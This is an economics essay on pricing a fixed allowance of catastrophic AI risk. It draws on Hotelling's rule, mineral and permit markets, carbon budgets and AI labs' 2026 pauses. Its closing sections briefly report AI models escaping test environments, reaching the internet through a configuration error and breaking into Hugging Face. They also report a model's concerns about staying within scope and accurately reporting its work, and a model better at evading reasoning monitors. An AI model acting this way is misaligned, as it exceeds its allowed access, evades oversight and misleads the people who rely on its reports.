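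The case is more extreme if the method costs nothing and arrives without warning. If it arrives in year 5, the 0.51 points the regulator has saved become worthless. With hindsight, the regulator should have charged nothing for scarcity. Companies would then have used 0.2 points a year and exhausted the allowance just as the method arrived, and their projects would have brought $44.2 billion in present value rather than $32.8 billion.

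This hindsight leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do. By going more slowly, the regulator gave up $11.4 billion of benefits and spared people half a point of risk. If avoiding a point of risk is worth more than about $22 billion in present value, the slower schedule was better, even though the saved points were never needed and their scarcity rent fell to zero.

In practice, a regulator has to plan without knowing whether the method will arrive. If it has a 5 percent chance of arriving each year, saved points have a 5 percent chance each year of becoming worthless, so until the method arrives the price has to follow the earlier path for a discount rate of 10 percent. The price starts at $30.2 billion, and the allowance lasts 12 years unless the method arrives first. The average price across all possible futures still grows at 5 percent a year, counting the price as zero once the method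 has arrived.

In this example, a regulator who plans for the 5 percent chance when there is none loses only about 2 percent of the benefits, and one who ignores the chance when it is real loses about the same.

Wrongly believing that a method is safe could do far more harm. If the method removes 90 percent of the risk, companies that pay nothing for risk use 0.02 points a year, and the 0.51 saved points last about 25 years. If it removes half, they last five years. If it removes none, companies use 0.2 points a year while none is recorded, and the saved points are gone in two and a half years. The regulator should therefore keep counting draws, and keep the unspent points, until it has good evidence about how well the method works.

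### Whether survival restores the allowance

In a 2016 forum discussion of risk contracts, participants disagreed about whether people who survive a risk get their allowance back. The LessWrong user SquirrelInHell had proposed the scheme in *Risk Contracts*. The post's sample contract starts with a budget of 5 in a trillion for the risk of destroying the world. Its holder subtracts the risk of every action from the budget and never lets it fall below zero.

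One commenter objected that "the budget replenishes". In the commenter's example, someone who drives to the cinema takes a small risk of dying, perhaps one in ten million. Before the trip, this looks like a loss. Once home unharmed, the person has as much to lose as before, so the trip used up nothing. The commenter made the same point about Russian roulette, since after an empty chamber the player still has the whole future ahead. SquirrelInHell answered that an action uses up the share of possible futures that, by the best estimate at the time, it was likely to destroy, and that a lucky outcome doesn't change that share.

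The commenter meant the chance of surviving from now on, and past risks are irrelevant to that. SquirrelInHell meant the chance of surviving from the day the budget began, and no later event can undo the reduction from past risks. An allowance as defined here limits the total risk from a fixed starting date, so SquirrelInHell's accounting is the right one for it.

If a regulator adopts the commenter's accounting anyway and restores the allowance after every release that people survive, using a point today takes nothing from later releases. There is then no reason to save points and no scarcity rent to pass from one year to the next. The allowance becomes a separate limit on each release. With a limit of 1 point and ten releases a year that each use all of it, the chance of catastrophe is 63 percent after ten years and 95 percent after thirty, and it approaches certainty as releases continue.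 A company could also get a 2-point model past the limit by releasing it in two stages of 1 point each.

The same thing happens with tiny budgets. If each of 7.4 billion people held the budget in SquirrelInHell's sample contract, the total would be 3.7 points. If those budgets were refilled once a year and fully used, they would add up to 74 points in twenty years, a 52 percent chance of catastrophe.

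The commenter recommended weighing each decision without any budget, not refilling one. A refilled allowance is worse than either a fixed total or weighing each decision, because it neither limits total risk nor prevents decisions that aren't worth their risk.

A government will still be strongly tempted to refill the allowance. Suppose it set its limit by deciding that a 1 percent risk from that day on was acceptable. Five years later, with half of the allowance gone, the same reasoning would again allow 1 percent from then on. The people who first applied it had no special status, and nobody can point to a fact that makes their starting date the correct one. The best reply is that anybody who intends to apply the rule repeatedly can see in advance that the total risk will exceed 1 percent. A government that wants the total to stay at 1 percent has to choose one starting date and keep it.

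The commenter also complained that budgets don't take account of what people learn by surviving. This is a better criticism, but it justifies a much smaller correction. Suppose assessors think a new kind of model is equally likely to be harmless or to have a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe per release. The first release carries a 10 percent risk. If nothing goes wrong, the chance that this kind of model is dangerous falls from 50 to 44 percent, and the risk of releasing a second one falls to 8.9 percent. The regulator should deduct about 1 point less for the second release, but has no reason to return the 10.5 points that the first one used. People learn even less from surviving smaller risks. If the dangerous kind had a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the estimated risk would fall only from 1 percent to 0.99 percent.

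### A limit that companies expect to give way

Companies save fewer points if they doubt that the limit will last. Suppose the regulator issues the 1-point allowance as permits that companies can use at any time, and everybody thinks there is a 50% chance that the government will abolish the limit in year 5. Abolition would make saved permits worthless, so companies will hold them until the decision only if the price would double when the limit is kept. The price starts at $25.9 billion instead of $44.9 billion and reaches $33.2 billion just before the decision. By then, companies have used 0.71 points, compared with 0.49 under a limit that nobody doubted.

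If the government keeps the limit after all, the price immediately doubles to $66.4 billion, and only 0.29 points are left. Companies that used their permits early then complain that they can't release anything, and the government faces more pressure to abandon the limit than if everyone had trusted it from the start. Doubt that a limit will last can therefore help to end it. Doubt also discourages safety research, because a safeguard that would save points after year 5 is worth only half as much to a company that expects an even chance of abolition.

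A regulator that sets the price directly can stop it from falling to $25.9 billion, which keeps companies from rushing their releases. But the regulator can't make them invest in safeguards for a limit they expect to disappear.

The AI Futures Project's proposal includes such a revision, since the limit would loosen if China sped up and tighten if China regulated too. Revisions in both directions do little to discourage saving, as in the example with even odds of a cut and an addition. Companies will rush only if they think the limit is more likely to loosen than to tighten.

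Companies have reasons to expect the limit to loosen. The group says that domestic regulation can last only a limited time, and that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. A company that believes this, and expects China to catch up in about a year, can work out roughly when the limit will loosen, and should use its points before then. It could also bring that date forward. The group says much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms discovered in America, so a strong American release may speed China up and so loosen the limit on the next release.

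Under a limit on everybody's risk, the response to Chinese acceleration would be the opposite. If Chinese laboratories unexpectedly use 0.25 points of the allowance, less is left for American companies, and in the example the price in year 5 should rise from $57.6 billion to $68.1 billion. Relaxing the threshold by 0.25 points would instead lower it to $50.3 billion. Which response is right depends on whether American restraint still reduces the total risk. If a Chinese laboratory would soon release an equally dangerous model anyway, blocking the American one prevents little. The regulator can account for that without changing the total by charging the American release only for the hazard it adds. But if Chinese models alone would use up the whole allowance, no American price can keep the total within it, and the government has to choose between a larger total and an agreement with China.

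The AI Futures Project's case for relaxing the limit is strongest here. A government that promises never to loosen it, whatever China does, may not be believed. If the government publishes a condition for loosening it, companies at least know what would have to happen first. This works best if the evidence that the condition has been met comes from someone other than the companies that would benefit.

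Abolishing a limit may also be more dangerous than never having had one. The AI Futures Project warns that under an international agreement, the world could build up a large stock of computing power that nobody is using to develop stronger models. If the agreement collapsed, that stock could produce a very fast takeoff. In the permit example, abolition raises draws from 0.13 to 0.2 points a year, but this assumes that companies have no backlog of projects or unused computers.

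SquirrelInHell's sample contract deducts from a holder's budget for the chance that whoever receives the budget next will break the terms, and it counts a breach as if it had destroyed the world. Under that contract, a government that handed a 1-point allowance to a successor with a 10 percent chance of abandoning it would use 10.5 points. It would be more reasonable to deduct for the risk that a breach would add. If abandoning the limit would add 5 points of risk, a 10 percent chance of that would use about half a point, which is half of the allowance, before the successor had approved any releases.

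## How the rule has fared in mines, permit markets and carbon budgets

Hotelling's rule predicts how the price of a scarce thing changes when its owners can sell it now or later. Economists have compared it with the prices of metals, oil, timber and pollution permits, and with the carbon prices that climate models recommend. The rule has failed most of the tests on mines but has done better for permits, which cost nothing to produce.

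### Mineral prices

Mineral prices haven't risen steadily over the long run. Livernois (2009), in *On the Empirical Significance of the Hotelling Rule*, surveys attempts to find a trend. Barnett and Morse (1963) looked at several commodities between 1870 and 1957 and found no clear rise in prices after adjusting for inflation, although the world was using up its ores faster and faster. Slade (1982) studied eleven metals and fuels from 1870 to 1978 and found that many of their prices fell until the 1960s and then began to rise.

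Slade's explanation was that the market price includes the cost of extraction, while Hotelling's rule applies only to the rent, the part left after that cost. Suppose a ton of ore sells for $100, of which $80 is cost and $20 is rent. If the cost falls by 2 percent a year as technology improves and the rent grows by 5 percent, the price drops to about $98 in year 7 and returns to $100 in year 14, when the rent has almost doubled. By year 40 the price is $176. An economist with records of only the first 14 years would see a nearly flat price and might conclude that the ore wasn't scarce.

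Later studies cast doubt on the U shape that Slade found. With thirteen more years of data, Berck and Roberts (1996) found that most price series showed no tendency to return to a fixed trend after a shock, so the upturn of the 1970s was no reason to expect further rises. Lee, List and Strazicich (2006) let each series change trend at the dates that best fitted its history. They found stable trends between those dates for all eleven commodities, but more of the trends fell than rose, and prices jumped both up and down when a trend broke. The direction of a trend can also depend on the correction for inflation. Svedberg and Tilton (2006) argued that standard indices overstate inflation, and with their adjustment the real price of copper from 1870 to 2000 rises instead of falling.

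Technology and new discoveries explain much of this. The cost of finding natural gas rose 2.7 percent a year, but Cuddington and Moss (2001) estimated that it would have risen about 22 percent a year without new technology. Discoveries lower the rent because they show that the stock is larger than owners thought. In 1987 the US Geological Survey estimated at most a 5 percent chance that the world still had 222 billion barrels of oil to discover and develop. By Livernois's count, the world has since produced 478 billion barrels and still has more than 1,000 billion in proven reserves, although some of that oil came from fields that geologists knew about in 1987.

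Livernois simulated a price that obeys the rule over 100 periods, with falling costs, four surprise increases in reserves and some random noise. Someone who saw only the first 50 or 60 periods would find almost no sign of the rule. So price records that don't seem to fit the rule don't disprove it. But if a market that follows the rule can produce almost any price history, the price history can't count as evidence for the rule either.

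### Measuring the rent itself

A better test is whether the rent, meaning the metal's price minus the cost of extracting the last ton, grows at the interest rate. Mines rarely publish that cost, so researchers have to estimate it. Farrow (1985) did so using one underground mine's confidential monthly records for 1975 to 1981, and the interest rate that fitted the data was negative in every version he tried. Young (1992) also found that the records of fourteen Canadian copper mines conflicted with the rule, and Halvorsen and Smith (1991) strongly rejected it for Canadian metal mining as a whole.

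Each of these tests checks the rule and the researcher's cost estimates together, so a failure could come from either. Slade and Thille (1997) retested the rule on Young's copper mines, allowing for the risk of holding ore, whose price varies a great deal, and could no longer reject it. But their test would seldom have rejected the rule even if it were false.

Market power can also create a gap between price and cost. One Canadian company dominated the world nickel market from the 1950s to the 1970s. Ellis and Halvorsen (2002) separated the effect of its market power from that of scarcity and found that market power explained most of the gap. Cairns (1981) had already estimated that the scarcity rent was at most 5 percent of the metal's value. Canada's known nickel reserves were then about 70 times a year's extraction, and at an interest rate of 5 percent, a dollar of rent 70 years away is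 worth 3 cents today. The rule therefore predicts a small rent, but a small rent is also hard to measure.

Old-growth trees in the American Pacific Northwest are several hundred years old, so nobody can replace them on any useful timescale. Logging companies bid at public auctions for the right to cut a tract, and the winning bid is close to a direct measure of rent. Livernois, Thille and Zhang (2006) adjusted the rule for the value of the land that cutting frees, and found that the bids implied a plausible interest rate of 8.6 percent. Livernois calls this the most favourable result in the literature, but adds that the volatile bids made the test weak.

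Another test uses the value of reserves still in the ground. If net prices rise at the interest rate, a barrel of oil has the same present value whenever its owner sells it, so an unextracted barrel should be worth today's price minus today's extraction cost. Miller and Upton (1985), in *A test of the Hotelling valuation principle*, compared the value of oil and gas companies' reserves with net prices and found the two about equal. But Adelman and Watkins (1992), in *Reserve asset values and the "Hotelling valuation principle"*, studied Canadian sales of oil and gas reserves and strongly rejected the principle. *Re-examining the Hotelling Valuation Principle* also rejected it, using data on Canadian royalty trusts, which own oil and gas fields and trade on the stock market. Between 2000 and 2006, the trusts were generally worth much less than the principle implies. The study's explanation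 is that prices were already high compared with their expected growth, but limits on production kept the owners from selling quickly.

This effect can be large. Suppose an oil field can yield only 10 percent of its remaining oil each year, the net price stays at $20 a barrel, and the discount rate is 5 percent. The average barrel comes out about ten years from now, so a barrel in the ground is worth $13.33 rather than $20. It would be worth $20 only if the net price rose by 5 percent a year.

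### Oil wells and model releases

Anderson, Kellogg and Salant (2018) show in *Hotelling under Pressure* that the price of oil strongly affects how much companies drill in Texas, but not how much existing wells produce. Underground pressure limits how fast oil can flow from a well and falls as the company extracts oil, so the company mainly chooses when to drill. In their model, a modified form of Hotelling's rule applies to the revenue from drilling a well minus its cost, not to the price of each barrel.

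The field in the example shows why companies don't hold back oil even when they expect a higher price. A barrel left in the ground this year doesn't become available next year, because the pressure lets it out only gradually over the following decades. Holding it back would pay only if the owner expected the net price to jump from $20 to more than $30 very soon.

Releasing an AI model resembles drilling a well, since one decision leads to years of draws on the allowance. Suppose companies release one model a year, and each model uses 0.02 points a year for five years. From the fifth year on, the models together use 0.1 points a year, of which only 0.02 comes from the newest release. If the regulator then blocks every new release, the existing models still use 0.08 points the next year, 0.06 the year after, and 0.2 in total before the last one retires. A regulator with 0.2 points unspent therefore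 has none available for new releases.

Unlike the oil in a shut well, the points that a withdrawn model would have used are available at once for something else. Draws from models in service could therefore respond to the price of risk, even though production from Texas wells doesn't respond to the price of oil. Whether they do depends on how the regulator charges. If a company pays for a model's lifetime hazard on release, it has no reason to withdraw the model when the price of risk later jumps, unless the regulator refunds unused points at the current price.

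For example, suppose a model would use another 0.1 points over the rest of its life and earn $6.3 billion. When the price of risk is $57.6 billion a point, as in year 5 of the earlier example, the refund is $5.8 billion and the company keeps the model running. If a cut in the allowance raises the price to $68.1 billion, the refund rises to $6.8 billion and the company withdraws the model.

### Sulphur permits

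Pollution permits avoid the main difficulty with mines, because issuing a permit costs nothing and the whole price is rent. Companies that can save permits for later years face the same choice as an owner of ore, so the price should rise at the interest rate as long as they hold saved permits. Once those are used up, the price can rise more slowly, because companies can't borrow permits from future years.

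The United States created such a market for sulphur dioxide in 1995 to reduce acid rain. The first phase, from 1995 to 1999, covered only the largest and dirtiest generating units, and the second covered nearly all fossil-fuel power stations under a much tighter limit. If companies had not saved permits, the required cut in emissions would have jumped from less than 2 million tons a year to about 7 million in 2000, and the permit price would have jumped too. Companies saved 11.65 million permits during the first phase, 30 percent of those issued.

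Ellerman and Montero (2005), in *The Efficiency and Robustness of Allowance Banking in the U.S. Acid Rain Program*, tested whether companies had saved the right number of permits. Between 1994 and 2003, the returns on permits had almost no correlation with the stock market, so holding permits didn't add to investors' overall risk and the safe interest rate was the appropriate discount rate. After inflation, this rate was between 2 and 5 percent in the years when companies made their plans. Ellerman and Montero then calculated how many permits companies should have saved under different assumptions. The actual savings closely matched the path for a discount rate of 4 percent and emissions that would otherwise have grown by 0.65 percent a year.

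Ellerman and Montero had expected to find too much saving, and had said so in earlier work, which makes the match between actual savings and their model more convincing. But the match isn't very precise evidence, because other combinations of discount rate and emissions growth would give similar savings, and forecasts from before and around the start of the programme had ranged from 2 million to 15 million permits. From 2000, companies used their savings more slowly than the model predicted. In 2002 they used 0.90 million permits, compared with 1.48 million in the original calculation and 1.21 million after allowing for lower interest rates. Ellerman and Montero think companies had come to expect higher emissions or a tighter limit. This is reasonable, but they could not observe companies' expectations.

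Savings are also a poor check on the price. The table shows the 1995 results of Ellerman and Montero's model under different assumptions about what power stations would have emitted without the programme.

| Emissions without the programme | Price in 1995 ($ a ton) | Permits saved in 1995 (million) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% higher | 162 | 2.11 |
| As estimated | 107 | 2.09 |
| 20% lower | 54 | 2.15 |

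The price in the top row is three times that in the bottom row, but companies save nearly the same number of permits. This is partly an accident of how the programme divided power stations between its two phases, and Ellerman and Montero warn that the same may not be true elsewhere. A regulator who saw companies saving about as many permits as planned could still be wrong by a factor of two about what the permits should cost.

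The price was much less orderly. Before the programme began, one informed estimate of the first-phase price was $250 a ton. The first official auction, in March 1993, cleared at $131, and by early 1996 the price was just under $70. Emissions were lower than expected because railway deregulation had made low-sulphur coal from the western states cheaper in the Midwest. The price then rose unevenly to an average of $185 in 2001. Ellerman and Montero describe this as a "stochastic Hotelling path".

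The growth rate depends heavily on the starting date. The price grew by about 4 percent a year before adjusting for inflation from the 1993 auction to 2001, but by almost 20 percent a year from its low point in 1996. Someone could therefore choose a starting date to confirm the rule or to refute it. The study of savings is more informative because it doesn't depend on a single starting price.

### When governments change the cap

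In 2004 the price of sulphur permits tripled after the government proposed the Clean Air Interstate Rule, which would have cut the cap by two thirds in two steps from 2010. Ellerman and Montero left that year out of their test because the proposal was too recent to judge and had not fully taken effect. The jump still supports the theory in one way, because companies could save permits for the tighter years, which made each permit more valuable immediately even though the 2004 cap had not changed.

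The result depends on whether old permits remain valid. Some proposals in Congress would have limited how many permits companies could carry over. Ellerman and Montero point out that this would have given companies a reason to use their saved permits before the change, raising emissions in the last years of the old cap.

In the first trading period of the European Union's carbon market, from 2005 to 2007, companies could not carry permits over into the next period. When emissions reports showed a surplus, the permits lost nearly all their value, while permits for the following period still had a substantial price. After that, companies could save permits, so later surpluses lowered the price, but not to near zero.

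European governments have since tightened the limit. The EU now aims to cut emissions from 1990 levels by 55 percent by 2030 and 90 percent by 2040, and to reach net zero in 2050. Gollier (2024), in *The cost-efficiency carbon pricing puzzle*, translates these targets into a carbon budget of 49 billion tons from 2021 to 2050. In his model, the best carbon price for the first half of that period is $213.50 a ton, compared with a market price of about $40 in early 2021. If the price stayed at $40 until 2035, it would have to average $443 in the second half, so permit holders could expect to earn 16 percent a year.

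Investors would not normally ignore such a return. Perhaps they expected cheaper technology than Gollier assumes, doubted that governments would keep to the targets, or could not hold enough permits for long enough. The comparison is also rough, since the market covers only part of Europe's emissions and Gollier's total covers all of them. It shows that the price was far from the level the announced total implied, not that the rule fails in the European market.

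### Carbon budgets

A carbon budget is the closest existing parallel to a risk allowance, because people choose the total. According to TSE Mag's *How to spend our carbon budget* (2024), the world can still emit 1,000 billion tons of carbon dioxide if warming is limited to 2 °C, and about 400 billion if it is limited to 1.5 °C. The world emitted about 1,000 billion tons over the past 30 years. Scientists can revise the budget when they learn how sensitive the climate is, but nobody can discover more of it as geologists discover oil.

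No world market trades permits for the whole carbon budget, so Gollier looks at carbon prices calculated with climate models. The database behind the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's fifth report contains 767 model runs with a world carbon price for both 2020 and 2050. The price grows by an average of 7.04 percent a year after inflation, with a median of 5.70 percent. If these runs used up a fixed carbon budget at the lowest cost, with no uncertainty, their prices would grow at the interest rate, which Gollier puts at about 1 percent.

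The gap arises mainly because the runs have to meet emissions targets for particular dates instead of dividing a total freely over time. These targets allow too much pollution early and require too much reduction later. They work like a ceiling for each month rather than an allowance for the whole period. Gollier suspects that they reflect governments' reluctance to accept high carbon prices now. The rule is useful here as a diagnostic, because a price path that climbs much faster than the interest rate suggests that making some of the reductions earlier would lower the total cost.

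Uncertainty explains part of the gap. Someone who cuts a ton of emissions now saves a permit whose later value is uncertain. If permits tend to be valuable when people are rich, they protect poorly against bad times, so investors want a higher return and the expected price has to grow faster than the safe rate. This happens when economic growth is uncertain, because a booming economy emits more and needs more reductions. Investors accept a lower return if permits tend to be valuable when people are poor, as happens when the uncertainty is about the size of the budget or the cost of clean technology. A smaller budget or expensive technology makes people poorer and permits more expensive at the same time.

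In Gollier's calculation for Europe, uncertainty about economic growth matters most. He finds that the expected price should grow by 3.5 percent a year when the safe rate is 1.2 percent. That is half the average growth rate in the 767 runs, so he concludes that uncertainty explains some but not all of the rapid price growth in those runs. Removing the uncertainty about the budget, which he assumed could easily be 5 billion tons above or below 49 billion, hardly changes the result.

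The starting price depends much more on the size of the budget. Doubling the budget from 49 billion to 98 billion tons would lower the best starting price from $213.50 to $54.

| Price in 2021–35 ($ a ton) | Expected price in 2036–50 | Growth (% a year) | Cost to welfare (% of consumption) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 443 | 16.0 | 1.51 |
| 100 | 415 | 9.5 | 1.35 |
| 150 | 392 | 6.4 | 1.26 |
| 213.5 | 362 | 3.5 | 1.22 |

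A starting price of $150, almost a third too low, makes the transition only 3 percent more expensive than the best plan, while a starting price of $40 makes it 24 percent more expensive. Similarly, an even schedule of good projects captured 98 percent of the possible benefit in the invented risk example.

Gollier's prices leave out the damage that carbon does, so they consist entirely of scarcity rent. He contrasts them with the prices in a 2016 American government report, which were based on estimates of the damage, with no limit on emissions. Those prices rose from $42 a ton in 2020 to $69 in 2050, or 1.65 percent a year, well below the report's 3 percent discount rate.

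### What carries over to a risk allowance

A risk allowance is more like a permit market than a mine, because a point of risk has no extraction cost and a regulator sets the total. The sulphur programme is therefore better evidence than copper or nickel of how companies would treat points they could save. It suggests they would save roughly the right number before a tighter period, and that the price would react quickly to news about the limit.

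The discount rates from these markets don't carry over to AI risk. Sulphur permit prices had little to do with the wider economy, but the price of AI risk might be closely tied to it. If AI turned out to be more valuable than expected, people would be richer and companies would pay more for points, so investors would want a return above the safe rate for holding them. If AI turned out to be more dangerous than expected, each release would use more points, and points would become scarce while people were worse off, so investors would accept a return below the safe rate. Nobody knows which effect would be larger. The prices in these markets also lack the correction for survival.

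Letting companies save permits would also produce the wrong price path if they ignored the value of survival. If they could trade permits freely and faced no other charge, the whole permit price would rise at the interest rate, when only the rent should. The price would start too low and rise too fast, so companies would take too much risk early. The regulator could correct this by charging for the value of survival in addition to requiring a permit, so that the permit price would be only the rent.

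The hardest difference to overcome is that power stations could measure their sulphur emissions, while no instrument measures the hazard of an AI model. When sulphur emissions turned out lower than expected, traders needed only two quarterly reports in 1995 to learn of the error, and the price adjusted within a year. Surviving a single release of an AI model reveals very little about its hazard.

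Even a long record without a catastrophe would not settle whether the assessors' risk estimates were accurate. Suppose they put each of a hundred releases at 1 point. The chance of surviving all hundred is 37 percent if they were right and 90 percent if their estimates were ten times too high, so survival would favour the lower figure by only about 2.5 to 1. By the assessors' count, the releases would have used 100 points, nearly twice the 51-point allowance for a 40 percent risk.

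## What could be observed as a sign of scarcity

There is no market price for a point of AI risk, so observers have to infer whether acceptable risk is running short. Possible signs are the price of permits if a government issued them, what companies pay to avoid risk, the releases they hold back, insurance premiums, and how much of the allowance is left. Scarcity affects most of these, but so do other things. Converting them to a price per point also requires an estimate of how many points a decision uses, and AI companies rarely publish such estimates.

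### Permit prices

The nearest thing to a permit market for AI risk is Christoph's 2026 proposal in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, cap their total computing power for a given period, and issue tradable permits measured in compute. Independent evaluations would set a multiplier for each developer, so a company with better safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run. Christoph chose compute because cloud providers already meter and bill for it, while judging a model's capabilities is subjective.

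The proposal leaves open whether developers could save permits for the next period. If unused permits lapse, the cap works like a monthly ceiling, and the price can't follow a rising path. If developers can save permits, today's price also reflects how scarce they expect permits to be later, as it did when American power companies saved sulphur permits. A positive price in a year when developers leave permits unused would then be a clear sign of scarcity, since nobody would pay for spare permits without expecting to need them later.

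Saving compute permits creates a problem because the danger of a unit of compute changes over time. Suppose better algorithms double the hazard of each unit every year. A developer who saves a permit for a year can then take twice as much risk with it. If the permit price rises by 5 percent, the price per point of risk falls by 47.5 percent, whereas Hotelling's rule requires it to rise. The regulator could prevent this by doubling every developer's multiplier each year, so that a permit always covers the same amount of hazard.

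An observer needs the assessors' estimates of how much risk each run uses to work out the price of risk. If the permits for a run cost $1 billion and the assessors estimate that it uses 0.02 points, developers appear to pay $50 billion a point. If the run actually uses 0.04 points, they pay $25 billion a point.

The observer also needs an interest rate to compare the price with. Government bond yields should already include the correction for survival, because a bond, like a saved point, is worthless after extinction. If investors expected three companies to use 1 point a month each, yields would be about 36 percentage points higher. Actual yields are far too low for that, so investors evidently expect much less danger. If they are wrong, a permit price that follows bond yields would rise too slowly.

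### Why the payout objection fails

A common objection to markets in extinction risk is that nobody could collect on a winning bet. A contract that pays $1 if AI kills everyone is worth nothing to its buyer, so its price would stay near zero even if every trader expected extinction.

This is a good objection to betting on extinction, but the buyer of a permit benefits while people are still alive. At $44.9 billion a point, a company that needs 0.1 points pays about $4.5 billion to release a model that it expects to earn more than that. The price depends on how many permits exist and how much the releases are worth. Traders don't have to agree about the danger, because assessors decide how many points each release uses.

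The permit price does not forecast catastrophe. Permits would be expensive if the regulator had issued very few, even if everybody thought AI was harmless. A jump in the price might only mean that somebody has built a more profitable model.

Another worry is that permits would go to the companies with the most to gain rather than the safest ones. That would happen if each permit covered one training run. Suppose company A's model would bring in $10 billion and use 0.4 points of the risk allowance, while company B's would bring in $8 billion and use 0.1 points. A would outbid B for a single-run permit. If permits were measured in points, A could pay at most $25 billion a point and B could pay up to $80 billion, so B would win.

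The bids still reflect what companies earn, which differs from what society gains. A company can't charge users for all the good its model does them, so its bid may be too low. But some of its profit may come from taking customers away from rivals, which makes its bid too high.

### What developers pay to avoid a point

Avoiding a point of risk is worth the current price of a point, so a developer should keep buying safeguards until the last point avoided costs that much. The cost of that last point could therefore indicate the price, even without a permit market. It should be the same for every developer and rise at the discount rate.

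Suppose one company could avoid another 0.1 points of risk for $2 billion, while a second has just spent $6 billion to avoid 0.1 points. If the first had bought the extra safeguards and the second had not, total risk would be the same and society would have saved $4 billion. A gap like this shows that the two companies don't face the same price for risk.

The cost of avoiding the last percentage point of risk is hard to observe, because companies report at most their total spending. According to AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), frontier laboratories spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on safety research and compliance. If the total were $1 billion a year and avoided a hundredth of a point, the average cost would be $100 billion a point. The last point probably costs more, because companies tend to buy the cheapest safeguards first. But $100 billion is only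 0.3 percent of the $34 trillion that Jones's method gives for a 1 percent risk to all Americans. If the invented figures are roughly right, the amount companies spend to avoid risk reflects a small part of the value of survival and includes nothing for scarcity.

Progress in safety research can also hide a rising price of risk. If safeguards become cheaper, a company that follows the rule buys more of them until the last one costs as much per point of risk removed as the price of risk. Its average cost per point may therefore fall while the price rises.

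Some companies publish details of large safety efforts, but nobody outside them can convert those details into points, or even tell whether the work avoided a tenth of a point or a ten-thousandth. For example, in late 2026 Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety, security and compliance, and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). It also dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

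### Releases and training runs that companies hold back

If a company gives up a benefit worth X to avoid d points of risk, it must value avoiding each point at X/d or more. If it goes ahead when waiting would have cost X and avoided d points, it values avoiding each point at X/d or less. For example, a company that pays $2 billion to avoid 0.1 points puts a price on risk of at least $20 billion a point. If it then refuses to pay $6 billion to avoid another 0.1 points, its price is at most $60 billion a point.

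In 2026, several companies made decisions of this kind.

| Decision | Length | What the company has said about the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back its Mythos model | February to June | It probably lost much of a lead of several months |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | 11 days in September | The pause had a competitive cost |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | About two to seven weeks | No figure |
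| Anthropic delays training its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | The delay is substantial in a close race |

GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October, according to Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held it back over concerns about how well it stayed "within scope and authorization" and how it reported its work to users, and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

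Customers probably lost less from the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra than it first appears, because they still had GPT-6 Astra and, from October, GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model. OpenAI claims that Terra matches GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark of professional tasks at a tenth of the price per token, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). Customers therefore lost only what GPT-6.1 Astra would have added to these models for a few weeks.

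Terra also meets OpenAI's highest threshold for dangerous cyber capabilities, so OpenAI has released one model at that level and held back another. If anyone knew how much of the risk allowance each model would use, these two decisions would set upper and lower limits on OpenAI's price of risk. Suppose Terra brought in $2 billion and used 0.02 points, while GPT-6.1 Astra would have brought in $1.5 billion and used 0.03. The price would then be between $50 billion and $100 billion a point.

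Nobody outside OpenAI can do this calculation with real numbers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to "sufficiently minimize" the risks of its most dangerous models but gives no probability for this. According to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company is still working towards full safety cases, which are structured arguments about risk like those in aviation. The safety report for GPT-6.2 Astra sorts dangerous capabilities into levels such as High and Critical. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes the report's finding that the new model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading some tests that monitor its reasoning. The delay therefore avoided a few weeks of risk from GPT-6.1 Astra, and then OpenAI released a model that may be more dangerous.

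If the delay cost $1 billion, an invented figure, and avoided 0.1 points of risk, the price of risk would be at least $10 billion a point. If it avoided 0.001 points, the price would be at least $1 trillion a point. Neither figure would prove scarcity, because both are below the value of survival, $34 trillion a point. At that value, a $1 billion delay is worthwhile if it avoids a 3 in 10 million chance of catastrophe, even if society has set no allowance. A delay is evidence of scarcity only if its cost per point avoided, X/d, is higher than the value of survival.

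The September pause raises another difficulty because its benefits may outlast it. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to reach the internet. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* dates the problem to 20 September and the restart to 1 October. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* puts the incident on 2 September, which doesn't fit the 11 days that OpenAI gives in ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

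During the campaign to test its defences, OpenAI's agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their test environments, and OpenAI repaired the flaws. The repairs also reduce the risk of later training runs, so d should include all of that reduction. X should include the continuing cost of training without internet access. In October, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found more vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, so the repairs were incomplete.

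More frequent pauses don't prove that the price of risk is rising. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August, gives two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. One was the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the other was early evidence that the coming Astra model might reach the Critical level. Both were new information about danger, and a company that raises its estimate of what a pause avoids from 0.01 to 0.1 points may start pausing even if it values each point exactly as before.

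Companies may also have commercial reasons to wait. A model that goes beyond its instructions annoys customers and exposes its maker to lawsuits. If the delay saves the company S in such costs, the lower limit on the price of catastrophic risk is (X − S)/d. If S is larger than X, the delay provides no information about that price.

Anthropic's delay is better evidence in this respect, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says no particular incident caused it. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on 30 November 2026, the day he announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If the share price measured the cost of the delay, that cost would be negative.

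But investors already knew about the delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary by Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October had mentioned a delay of more than a month, and that index funds had to buy the shares on the day of the announcement. Even without these complications, a fall in the share price would have measured only what investors expected to lose.

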